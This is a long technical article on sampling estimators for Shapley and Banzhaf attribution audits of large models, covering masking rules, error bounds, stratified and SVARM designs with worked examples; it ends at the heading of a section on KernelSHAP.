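# Sampling methods for affordable attribution audits of very large models

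## What an attribution audit estimates and why it is expensive

An attribution audit measures how far one output of an AI model depended on particular parts of its input. For example, the auditor may want to know whether a loan refusal depended on the applicant's gender, or which of twenty retrieved documents a chatbot's answer was based on. Part of the demand for these audits comes from the law. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the adverse action notices required by the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

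Large models are hard to inspect internally, and outsiders can often reach them only through a paid interface. An auditor can still remove part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. This method is called perturbation attribution. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces its logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance.

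A single comparison takes one extra run. A full audit takes many more because parts of an input overlap or work only in combination, so the effect of removing one part depends on which others are still there. With n parts, there are 2^n combinations to consider.

### From a question to a value function

The auditor first divides the input into n features, which are units that can be removed separately, such as words, sentences, documents or table columns. A coalition S is the set of features that stay in. The auditor masks the rest by deleting or replacing them, runs the model on the result and records a number v(S), where v is the value function. Each run of the model on a perturbed input is a model call, and m is the number of calls an audit makes.

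Covert and colleagues showed that 26 explanation methods differ only in three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to record, and how to condense the recorded numbers into one score per feature. Any combination is possible, and an attribution has no definite meaning until the auditor has made all three choices.

For a classifier the recorded behaviour is usually the probability of the decision in dispute. A language model produces text, so the auditor has to turn text into a number. *ContextCite*, a 2024 method for tracing an answer to its sources, uses the probability that the model assigns to its original response once some of the sources are gone (*ContextCite* (2024) calls the removals ablations). *DeltaTrace* (2026) works with the logarithm of such a probability, summed over the tokens of a chosen span 𝒯 in a stored response y:

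$$v(S)=\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\log p(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_{<t})$$

Here x_S is the prompt with everything outside S masked. Since the response is fixed, the model doesn't need to generate a new one. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, instead had the model generate a new answer for each coalition and compared it with the original using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). This works without access to token probabilities, but it measures something different, because a stored response can become less probable while the model still gives the same answer.

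### Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values

Write N for the full set of features. The cheapest attribution removes one feature at a time from the complete input:

$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}}=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

This leave-one-out score takes n + 1 calls for all n features. Its weakness shows up in a small example with three passages. Passages A and B carry the same evidence, which is worth 0.8 if either is present. Passage C adds 0.1 on its own. The eight values are:

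| Coalition S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.8 |
| A, C | 0.9 |
| B, C | 0.9 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 |

Removing A from the full set changes nothing because B is still there, and removing B changes nothing because A is still there. Leave-one-out therefore assigns 0 to A, 0 to B and 0.1 to C, which ranks the weakest passage highest. This situation is common, since documents collected to answer a single query tend to overlap in content (*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, 2026).

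Scoring each feature by removing it can also produce the opposite error, a total that is too high. Naudot and colleagues give the example of two features that are worth 1 together and 0 separately. Removing either one loses the whole value, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, twice what the pair is worth.

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, avoids both problems by looking at every coalition a feature could join. The change from adding feature i to a coalition, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is its marginal contribution. The Shapley value averages these contributions so that every coalition size has equal total weight:

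$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

For passage A the sum has four terms:

| S | Weight | Marginal contribution of A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.267 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.133 |
| B, C | 1/3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.4. Passage B has the same value by symmetry, and C's value is 0.1 because it contributes 0.1 to every coalition. The three values sum to 0.9, which equals v(N) − v(∅). This property is called efficiency. Musco and Witter (2024) recall in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency together with symmetry, additivity and a score of zero for any feature that never changes anything.

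The Banzhaf value drops the weighting by size and treats all coalitions without feature i alike:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Banz}}=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{2^{n-1}}$$

Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) note in *Kernel Banzhaf* that many consider the Banzhaf value more intuitive than the Shapley value for AI applications. The two agree in the example, where A's four contributions average 0.4, but they differ once there are more copies. If ten passages carry the same evidence, each has a Shapley value of 0.08 but a Banzhaf value of only 0.8/2⁹, or about 0.0016, because a passage matters only in the rare coalition that contains none of the other nine. Banzhaf values need not sum to any fixed total, so an auditor who reads them as shares of the output would wrongly conclude that the ten identical passages hardly mattered.

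Leave-one-out is still the right method if the auditor wants to know whether the model's answer would have changed without passage A. It would not have, so the correct value is 0. A Shapley value of 0.4 means that A can supply evidence worth 0.8 and that the credit is split between A and one equal substitute. It does not mean that deleting A lowers the score by 0.4. Auditors looking for a hidden dependence usually want the Shapley value, because leave-one-out misses any influence that occurs twice in the input.

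### What stands in for a missing feature

The formulas take v as given. Most models, however, accept only complete inputs, so "without the applicant's gender" has no meaning until the auditor decides what to put in the gap. Chen and colleagues distinguish three main choices. Let f be the model, x the input under audit, and S̄ the features outside S:

| Masking rule | Value function | What fills the gap |
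|---|---|---|
| Baseline | v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄) | values from one fixed reference input b |
| Marginal | v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)] | values from a population, drawn without regard to x_S |
| Conditional | v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | values that plausibly go with x_S |

A baseline is simple, but the result depends on the reference. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model applied to a man, with zero as the baseline for every feature. The attribution for gender is 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1. The model and the man are the same in both cases, but the coding changes what zero means.

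Marginal masking reduces the problem by averaging over many references, but it also creates inputs that could not occur, such as a very low body weight with a very high body mass index. Conditional masking keeps inputs realistic but can attribute part of the score to features the model never uses. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) illustrates this with a model that computes y² and ignores its other input, x. The case under audit has x = 5 and y = 5, a rare combination, while all other cases have small values and an average score of 2.5. Knowing either x or y is enough to identify the rare case, so the expected score rises from about 2.5 to 25 whichever the auditor restores first, and each input receives half of the difference, 11.25. The paper also reports this effect on real data, in a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten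 features. The seven unused features had non-zero conditional Shapley values, but their baseline values were all zero.

In a fairness audit, conditional masking could wrongly suggest that a model uses an attribute that plays no part in its computation. Chen and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can be useful when the concern is that a model relies on a protected class through correlated features. Baseline or marginal masking suits an auditor who wants to know which features the model computes with. Conditional masking is better for finding out what information about the person reaches the decision, but it is much harder to carry out because someone has to model how the features are related.

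The three passages show how much the masking rule matters. Suppose the auditor replaces a missing passage with another from the archive instead of deleting it, and half of the possible replacements for A or B carry the same evidence. With both passages gone, the evidence is still present three times out of four, so the value of the empty coalition rises from 0 to 0.6. A's marginal contribution when B is absent falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and its Shapley value falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the same as C's. Both Shapley values for A are correct under their own masking rules. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each background distribution. Because an attribution always depends on a masking rule, a report that omits the rule cannot be checked.

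### The exact cost

The Shapley formula gives each of the 2^n values v(S) a nonzero weight, so if the auditor knows nothing about the shape of v, a single missing value can change the result by any amount. Exact shortcuts exist for linear models and decision trees, but not for neural networks in general. The table assumes one call per coalition and one second per call.

| Features n | Calls, 2^n | Time |
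|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10²² years |

An exact audit of ten documents is thus feasible, one of twenty takes a great deal of computation, and one of a hundred sentences is infeasible on any hardware. The operation counts of Naudot and colleagues imply that a program that processes features one at a time and stores no results makes n · 2^n calls, or 10,240 instead of 1,024 for ten features. Under marginal masking, each v(S) is an average over K replacement inputs, which multiplies the number of calls by K.

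In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 credit decisions using ten features, 1,024 coalitions and 100 replacement rows. This required roughly 920 million evaluations of a small tabular model and took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics card. The same number of calls to a language model, at one second each, would take 29 years.

### Estimators and their errors

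Auditors therefore evaluate a sample of coalitions and estimate the rest. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, note that the feasible number of evaluations is typically far smaller than 2^n. An estimator is any rule that estimates φ_i from the sampled values. A simple one repeatedly draws a coalition without feature i, using the Shapley weights as probabilities, and averages i's marginal contributions. Each draw takes two calls.

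For passage A, half of the draws return 0.8 and half return 0. The average over infinitely many draws is 0.4, the true value, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning it does not systematically overestimate or underestimate. Its results still vary from one audit to the next, and variance measures this spread. A single draw is always off by 0.4, so its variance is 0.16. Averaging k draws reduces the variance to 0.16/k.

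Unlike the sampling estimator, leave-one-out is a biased estimate of A's Shapley value with no variance. It returns 0 every time, so its bias is −0.4. Mean squared error, the expected squared distance from the true value, accounts for both bias and variance because it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. For leave-one-out it is 0.16, the same as for a single random draw. Averaging a hundred draws reduces the sampling estimator's error to 0.0016, while repeating leave-one-out a hundred times leaves its error at 0.16.

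Mean squared error describes an average over many audits, but an auditor who has run only one wants a guarantee about that audit. An (ε, δ) guarantee means that the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most the variance divided by ε². With the variance above, 0.16/k, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the auditor needs (0.16/k)/0.01 to be at most 0.05, which requires k = 320 draws, or 640 calls.

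Sampling is unnecessary for three passages, because eight calls give the exact answer. But the number of draws needed per feature does not depend on n, the number of features. If a feature's marginal contributions lie between 0 and 0.8, the variance of one draw cannot exceed 0.16, and 320 draws are enough for that feature whether the input has three features or a hundred. At two calls per draw, sampling each of a hundred features separately would take 64,000 calls, which is still too many for most audits but far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ needed for an exact calculation. Better estimators reuse each call for several features.

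The meaning of ε can differ between guarantees. The ε above is a distance on the scale of the attributions. In Musco and Witter's theorem, which concerns a variant of the regression-based estimator KernelSHAP, ε limits how much worse the fitted regression is than the best possible one, and bounding the attributions takes a further step.

### Three sources of error

Such guarantees cover only the error that comes from sampling coalitions. Two others separate an audit's figure from what the auditor wanted to know. Let ṽ(S) be the score actually recorded for each coalition, v(S) the average score over all the answers the model might have given, and v* the value function that would match the auditor's question perfectly. Then

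$$\hat\phi_i-\phi_i(v^*)=\big[\hat\phi_i-\phi_i(\tilde v)\big]+\big[\phi_i(\tilde v)-\phi_i(v)\big]+\big[\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(v^*)\big]$$

The first bracket comes from sampling coalitions, the second from randomness in the model's answers, and the third from the choice of mask. Sampling more coalitions shrinks only the first.

When the model writes a new response for each call, its answers vary randomly, so the attributions are noisy even if the audit scores all 2^n coalitions. The amount of noise depends on the attribution method. With ten features and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each score, the noise left after full enumeration is about 1.41σ for leave-one-out, 0.22σ for the Shapley value and 0.06σ for the Banzhaf value, which spreads its weight most evenly. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) reported consistent results for scoring training data, where v(S) is the performance of a model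 trained on S and is noisy because training is random. Reruns produced inconsistent rankings, and the Banzhaf value outperformed both alternatives at tasks such as detecting bad data.

Repeated calls on the same coalition reduce this error. If every call draws a fresh answer, some of the noise also averages out across coalitions. But when the auditor compares every answer with one original response, a quirk of that response affects all the scores and does not average out in this way. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) varied the number of random value functions and the number of sampled orderings separately, and found in its experiments that the random value functions were the dominant source of variance. Where that holds, an auditor gains more from repeating calls than from adding coalitions. Scoring a fixed response, as *DeltaTrace* does, avoids the randomness of newly written answers.

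The choice of mask is the hardest of the three to notice. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose refusal one run attributes mainly to her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run of the same procedure on the same model names savings, checking account status and credit history instead. Sampling too few coalitions may be part of the reason, since this dataset has 16 features and each run used at most 1,024 coalitions. But KernelSHAP's explanations also disagreed between runs on the study's other three datasets, which had only eight or ten features, so the same limit covered every coalition. The runs differed in the random set of 100 rows that supplied values for the masked features. Hwang and colleagues treat those rows as part of the quantity being estimated, so a new set defines a new value function.

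Masking can also distort every run in the same direction, which makes the result look stable. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant regions changes the label to healthy, even though the tumour is still visible. The classifier was trained on complete scans, and its predictions on masked ones shift towards one class. They call this missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs.

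Masking can create artefacts in text too. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a dedicated mask token and claims that this avoids such artefacts. Sridhar and colleagues replaced words with a placeholder in medical exam questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and found a bias that needed correcting. An auditor should probably test a placeholder before trusting it. Substituting other names is a safer and more direct way to test whether a name mattered than masking it.

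The remedy from Sridhar and colleagues fits a simple linear correction to the model's output scores, so that predictions on masked inputs agree better with those on intact ones. It takes little compute and reduced the bias on images, text and tables. However, the attributions then describe the corrected model, and a correction trained to restore the original prediction could also weaken some real effects of removing evidence. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a developer can deliberately hide a model's use of race or gender. Because masked inputs look unlike ordinary ones, the developer can build a model that ignores these attributes on masked inputs and uses them everywhere else. Sampling more coalitions under the same masking rule would not reveal this.

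## Guarantees for permutation sampling and stratified designs

Once the value function is fixed, the auditor can calculate in advance how many calls will keep the sampling error below a chosen limit. The simple estimator described above takes two calls for each marginal contribution. Castro, Gómez and Tejada, in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009), proposed a method that takes about one. This method, now called permutation sampling, is the baseline for most later estimators.

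### The permutation sampler

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model once with every feature masked and once on the full input, and record v(∅) and v(N).
2. Draw a random ordering of the n features, with all orderings equally likely.
3. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the features one at a time in that order and run the model after each.
4. Credit each feature with the change in the score at the moment it came in.
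5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for k orderings and average each feature's credits.

In the three-passage example, adding the passages in the order B, C, A gives scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, so B gets 0.8, C gets 0.1 and A gets 0. Passage A gets 0.8 in the three orderings where it comes before B and 0 in the other three, so its average is 0.4, which is its exact Shapley value. The average over all orderings always equals the Shapley value because a feature is equally likely to take any position. The number of features ahead of it is then uniform between 0 and n − 1, which reproduces the Shapley weights.

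Each ordering takes n − 1 new calls because all orderings share the two endpoints. The credits within an ordering always add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates have the right total even after one ordering. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

### How many permutations are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average of independent draws when only their range is known. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, applied it to permutation sampling. If a feature's marginal contributions lie in an interval of width r, then after k permutations

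$$P\big(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2k\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)$$

This covers one feature. For a statement about all n, the auditor adds a union bound: the probability that at least one estimate is off by ε cannot exceed the sum of the n separate probabilities. Setting that sum equal to δ and solving for k gives

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

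If v is a probability, each marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r = 2. For n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives (2/0.0025) · ln 4000, or about 6,600 permutations. At about 100 calls each, that is roughly 660,000 calls, or nearly eight days at one second per call.

One feature alone would need 2,952 permutations, and the union bound that covers the other 99 raises the number by a factor of only 2.2. The range of the contributions matters more, because k grows with its square. *Efficient Sampling Approaches to Shapley Value Approximation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) states the one-feature result with r as the range of v itself and a correspondingly larger constant. An auditor who puts the range of v into the formula above would run a quarter of the permutations needed. That is enough only if restoring a feature never lowers the score, since the contributions then lie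 between 0 and 1. This condition isn't guaranteed for a language model, because restoring a misleading document can make the original answer less likely.

An error of 0.05 is also too large to separate an average feature from one that does nothing, because the hundred Shapley values add up to at most 1 and so average at most 0.01. Tightening ε to 0.01 multiplies the number of calls by 25, to more than 16 million. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) defines ε more strictly, as a limit on the distance between the whole vector of estimates and the true vector. Its bound multiplies the number of permutations by n, so ε = 0.05 would take about 66 million calls in the example.

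### Bounds that use the variance

The range describes the worst that could happen, while the variance describes how much a feature's contributions actually differ. If their standard deviation σ is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives the other sample size of Maleki and colleagues, k ≥ σ²/(δε²). Bernstein's inequality, a classical result, uses both the range and the variance. For σ = 0.1, r = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, the numbers of permutations are:

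| Inequality | One feature | All 100 features, with a union bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2,952 | 6,636 |
| Chebyshev | 80 | 8,000 |
| Bernstein | 128 | 288 |

Chebyshev's inequality works well for one feature but poorly for a hundred, because the union bound allows each feature a failure probability δ of only 0.0005, and Chebyshev's sample size grows in proportion to 1/δ. The sample sizes from the other two bounds grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

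Castro, Gómez and Tejada had also used the variance, but they relied on the central limit theorem to treat the average of many draws as normally distributed. For one feature with σ = 0.1, this gives a sample size of just 16 permutations. Maleki and colleagues objected that the theorem holds only as the number of draws goes to infinity. With finitely many draws from an unknown distribution, the auditor cannot tell how much error the normal approximation adds.

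The objection matters for features with rare effects. Suppose a feature changes the score by 1 in one coalition out of a hundred and otherwise does nothing. Its Shapley value is 0.01 and its standard deviation is almost exactly 0.1. The effect has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 draws, and a single appearance puts the estimate at 0.0625, outside the margin. The failure rate is therefore 15%, three times the stated 5%.

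### Stratifying by coalition size

Part of the variance comes from mixing small coalitions with large ones. A piece of evidence often matters a lot when little else is present and hardly at all when the input is nearly complete. Stratified sampling divides the coalitions into groups, called strata, and samples each stratum separately. Maleki and colleagues group coalitions by size, which suits the Shapley value because it is the unweighted average of the n stratum means.

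Let μ_s and σ_s² be the mean and variance of feature i's marginal contributions to coalitions of size s. The variance of one unstratified draw then splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\sigma_s^2+\frac1n\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}(\mu_s-\phi_i)^2$$

The left-hand sum is the variance within coalition sizes, and the right-hand sum is the variance between them. The variance of an ordinary sample's estimate includes both, because chance decides how many coalitions of each size are drawn. If the auditor gives every size the same share of the draws, the between-size part disappears. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, derive this and conclude that stratifying with proportional shares can never increase the variance for a given number of draws.

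For passage A the split looks like this:

| Size of S | Contributions of A | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average variance within coalition sizes is 0.053 and the variance between them is 0.107, which add up to the 0.16 calculated earlier. Stratifying by size removes the variance between sizes, which is two thirds of the total. With ten identical passages, it removes all the variance, because each passage contributes 0.8 to the empty coalition and 0 to every other, so size alone determines the contribution.

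Stratifying by coalition size helps less when a feature's contribution depends on which other features are present rather than how many. If A and its single duplicate B are among a hundred features, the size of a coalition is a weak guide to whether it contains B, and stratification removes only 34% of A's variance. The design of Maleki and colleagues also does not use a chain of successive coalitions, so each marginal contribution again takes two model calls. With the same number of calls, it therefore beats permutation sampling only if it removes more than half the variance, which it does not do here.

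Comparisons that count marginal contributions don't show this computing time. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024) argue in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* for counting single evaluations of v instead, because the running time comes from those evaluations.

### Dividing the draws between strata

Equal shares are safe but seldom the best choice. A stratum whose contributions hardly vary needs few draws, and the auditor can use the rest where the values are more spread out. With stratum weights w_j, standard deviations σ_j and k draws in total, the variance is lowest when

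$$k_j=k\,\frac{w_j\sigma_j}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

This is Neyman allocation. Take two equally weighted strata with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1, means of 0.5 and 0.1, and 100 draws:

| Design | Draws per stratum | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No stratification | left to chance | 0.00125 |
| Equal allocation | 50 and 50 | ¼(0.16/50 + 0.01/50) = 0.00085 |
| Neyman allocation | 80 and 20 | ¼(0.16/80 + 0.01/20) = 0.000625 |
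| Neyman allocation with the strata confused | 20 and 80 | ¼(0.16/20 + 0.01/80) = 0.00203 |

Equal allocation would need 136 draws to match optimal allocation. But the auditor doesn't know the standard deviations beforehand, and an allocation based on wrong ones can be worse than not stratifying at all.

Maleki and colleagues use the range of marginal contributions in each stratum, so they don't have to estimate the variances. They assume that a coalition's score is bounded in proportion to its size s, so the range of a marginal contribution also grows with size, and they allocate draws in proportion to (s + 1)^(2/3). With a hundred features, the largest coalitions get over 21 times as many draws as the smallest. This allocation suits a cost that grows as more people share it, but it wastes draws on large coalitions when the score is a probability, whose range is the same at every size.

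Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues (2017), in *Improving polynomial estimation*, applied optimum allocation to Shapley value estimation and reported gains from stratification of around 30% on average. The method usually has two stages, with a pilot sample to estimate each σ_j and a main sample divided accordingly. If a feature matters in only one in a hundred of a stratum's coalitions, ten pilot draws will miss the effect about 90% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then 0, and Neyman allocation assigns no further draws to the stratum. This is a serious failure in an audit for hidden dependence, so a minimum number of draws per stratum is a sensible precaution.

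### Learning the allocation during the audit

Burgess and Chapman (2021), in *Approximating the Shapley Value Using Stratified Empirical Bernstein Sampling*, replace the two stages with a decision after every draw. They use an empirical Bernstein bound, which limits the error using the known range and the variance observed so far. The method starts with two draws from every stratum, the minimum for estimating a variance. It then calculates, for each stratum, how narrow the overall bound would become with one more draw there if the observed variance stayed the same. It draws from the stratum that gives the narrowest bound, updates the variance and repeats until the budget runs out.

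An earlier version of the work, Burgess and Chapman's *Stratified Finite Empirical Bernstein Sampling* (2019), includes a simpler form of the bound for known variances, which shows how the allocation works. Let D_j be the width of the range in stratum j. When sampling with replacement, the error stays below the following limit with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\sqrt{4\ln\frac2\delta\ \sum_j\frac{w_j^2}{k_j}\left(\frac{D_j^2}{17}+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{2}\right)}$$

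Because of the range term, a stratum keeps receiving draws even if every value so far has been identical. This guards against the pilot problem but increases the variance. In the two-stratum example with D_j = 1, minimising the bound leads to about 60 and 40 draws instead of 80 and 20, which raises the variance from 0.000625 to 0.00073.

The loss can be larger. Burgess and Chapman built a test with two strata of 1,000 points each, one with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other all zeros except for a few ones. When there were very few ones, their method did worse than Neyman allocation with the true variances. It still did worse when they gave it the true variances, which rules out the need to estimate them as the cause. The range term is probably responsible, because the formula above would give 43% of the draws even to a stratum containing only zeros.

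The bound is a good guide for allocating samples even where it fails as a guarantee. In their 2019 experiments, Burgess and Chapman minimised a 50% confidence limit, whereas an auditor would want to report one at 95%. The 2021 paper suggests that understating the ranges may be advisable, since the allocation depends more on the shape of the bound than on its size. An auditor who understates the ranges can still use the estimates but can no longer quote the bound.

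The method outperformed earlier stratified designs on nearly all of the paper's tests, which used games with 15 players. However, some of the budgets were so large that an exact calculation could have needed fewer calls. Sampling a hundred marginal contributions per stratum can take 45,000 calls, whereas the exact answer takes 32,768. With a hundred features, there are 10,000 combinations of feature and coalition size, so the two starting draws for each would take 40,000 calls before any adaptation began.

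### Making one call count for many features

All the methods so far use each marginal contribution for only one feature, although the coalition behind it contains or omits every other feature. Zhang and colleagues identify this as the main bottleneck. They also show that storing old scores doesn't solve it, because the auditor would have to evaluate all 2^n coalitions to use every sampled coalition in marginal contributions for all features.

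To reduce the number of calls, Jia and colleagues estimate differences between pairs of Shapley values instead of marginal contributions. Each call scores a random coalition, which gives information about every pair of features with one member in the coalition and one outside it. Under their strict definition of ε, the number of calls grows as n(log n)² instead of n² log n.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the Shapley value of feature i is also an average of complementary contributions, v(S) − v(N∖S), over the coalitions S that contain i, with every coalition size weighted equally. Two evaluations of v therefore update the estimates for all n features, because the same difference with its sign reversed applies to the features outside S.

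Passage C shows the drawback. Its marginal contribution is 0.1 in every coalition, so a single permutation gives its exact value. Its complementary contributions are −0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their average under the Shapley weights is 0.1, but each one also includes the effects of A and B.

Allocating samples across coalition sizes also becomes harder, because a size with high variance for one feature can have low variance for another. Zhang and colleagues choose sizes that reduce the summed variance of all features. At each step, a second version of their method uses an empirical Bernstein bound to pick the coalition whose features have the largest combined uncertainty.

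Kolpaczki and colleagues go furthest and drop differences between coalitions altogether. Their estimator SVARM splits the Shapley value into two averages:

$$\phi_i=\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-,\qquad \phi_i^+=\mathbb E[v(S\cup\{i\})],\qquad \phi_i^-=\mathbb E[v(S)]$$

Here S is a coalition without i, drawn with the Shapley weights. SVARM estimates the two averages from separate coalitions. Half of its calls score coalitions A⁺ whose size s has probability proportional to 1/s, and each score updates φ_i⁺ for every feature i in A⁺. The other half score coalitions A⁻ whose complements are drawn the same way, and each score updates φ_i⁻ for every feature i outside A⁻. The factor 1/s corrects for larger coalitions being more likely to contain any given feature.

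A feature falls into A⁺ with probability 1/H_n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For a hundred features H_n is 5.19, so one call updates 19 features on average. The variance bound follows from this:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\le\frac{2H_n}{m-2n}\big(\sigma_i^{+2}+\sigma_i^{-2}\big)$$

The 2n calls subtracted from m are a warm-up that gives each average its first value. The terms σ_i⁺² and σ_i⁻² are the variances of the scores with and without feature i. If these variances stay bounded as n grows, the error bound grows with log n. The corresponding bound for permutation sampling grows with n, because m calls yield only m/n contributions per feature.

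Stratified SVARM also sorts the scores by coalition size, giving each feature 2n averages, one for each size with and without the feature. Any coalition belongs to exactly one of them for each feature, so one call now updates all n features. The method evaluates every coalition of size 1, n − 1 and n exactly, then collects a first value for each remaining average. For a hundred features this takes 1,141 calls. The variance bound becomes

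$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\le\frac{2\ln n}{n\,\bar m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n-3}\big(\sigma_{i,\ell}^{+2}+\sigma_{i,\ell+1}^{-2}\big)$$

where m̄ is the number of calls left after the preparation. The dependence on n is about the same as for SVARM. The improvement lies in the variances, which now compare only coalitions of equal size.

These bounds depend on how much the *scores* vary, while permutation sampling depends on how much a feature's *contributions* vary. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 overall and 0.1 among coalitions of equal size. With a hundred features and 10,000 calls, the standard errors are as follows (for the two SVARM methods, upper limits from the bounds):

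| Feature | Permutation sampling | SVARM | Stratified SVARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions with standard deviation 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.0045 |
| No effect in any coalition | 0 | 0.014 | 0.0045 |

Permutation sampling gives exactly 0 for a feature that never changes the score, whereas the SVARM methods give the difference between two noisy averages. Permutation sampling may therefore be better for showing that a protected attribute has no influence, while Stratified SVARM may be better for ranking the influential documents.

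Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of stratification in another way. To a first approximation, averaging within groups works like subtracting a rough prediction of v for each group, so only deviations from that prediction add to the error. Their formula for this leading part of the error covers several families of estimators and is accurate once m is larger than n by a power of log n.

A tighter analysis is unlikely to remove the logarithm. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) studies an estimator that samples all coalition sizes with equal probability and reuses every sampled coalition for all features. It proves a variance bound that grows as log n and constructs a value function for which the variance grows at this rate. For joint effects of two features, the growth is proportional to n.

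### What the guarantees require

Kolpaczki and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to derive an (ε, δ) guarantee for SVARM. Adding a union bound and setting ε = δ = 0.05 with v between 0 and 1 gives these totals:

| Features n | Permutation sampling, calls | SVARM, calls | Exact calculation, calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48,000 | 125,000 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 664,000 | 260,000 | about 10³⁰ |
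| 1,000 | 8.5 million | 433,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

For ten features, both guarantees require far more computation than calculating the exact answer. At a hundred features, SVARM's bound is smaller by a factor of only 2.6, because its larger constants offset much of the gain from replacing n with a logarithm. The advantage becomes large at a thousand features.

Stratified SVARM has a much worse guarantee than SVARM, although it was clearly more accurate in most of the paper's experiments. The same calculation for a hundred features gives about 28 million calls. The guarantee is worse because the proof must ensure that each of the many averages receives enough values, and it adds up the failure probabilities of all of them. An estimator with a worse guarantee can therefore be the more accurate one.

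Hoeffding's inequality also requires a range that the auditor knows before sampling. Probabilities and cosine similarities have known ranges, but the summed log-probability that *DeltaTrace* uses has no lower bound. The auditor can impose a floor, which slightly changes the value function. Using the widest gap seen in the sample instead is not safe, because the sample may have missed a coalition with an extreme score.

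The draws must also be independent, although Hoeffding showed that his inequality still applies to sampling without replacement. Contributions within one permutation depend on each other, but the union bound doesn't require independence. The auditor has to fix k in advance, because stopping when the estimates look stable invalidates the guarantee. The estimator must also be unbiased. Pollmann and Staudacher show that Owen sampling, a widely used method based on an integral form of the Shapley value, is biased, and they propose unbiased stratified and reweighted versions.

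The bounds are loose mainly because they treat every feature as if it could be highly influential. If restoring a feature never lowers the score, the contributions in each permutation are non-negative and sum to at most 1, so the variances of all hundred features also sum to at most 1. But Hoeffding's inequality allows each feature a variance of 0.25, or 25 in total. If most features have little effect, the true error after 6,600 permutations will be far below 0.05. The Bernstein figure of 288 permutations, or about 29,000 calls, is closer to what such an audit needs.

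The auditor can use that figure only by assuming a small variance, but a feature with a small variance can still be harmful. The feature that changes the score by 1 in one coalition out of a hundred meets the assumption, yet there is a 5.5% chance that 288 permutations never reveal its effect and the audit reports 0. The guarantee still holds, because the true value of 0.01 is within 0.05 of the estimate, but the audit has missed a feature that decides the outcome in some contexts.

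## Guarantees for KernelSHAP and related regression estimators
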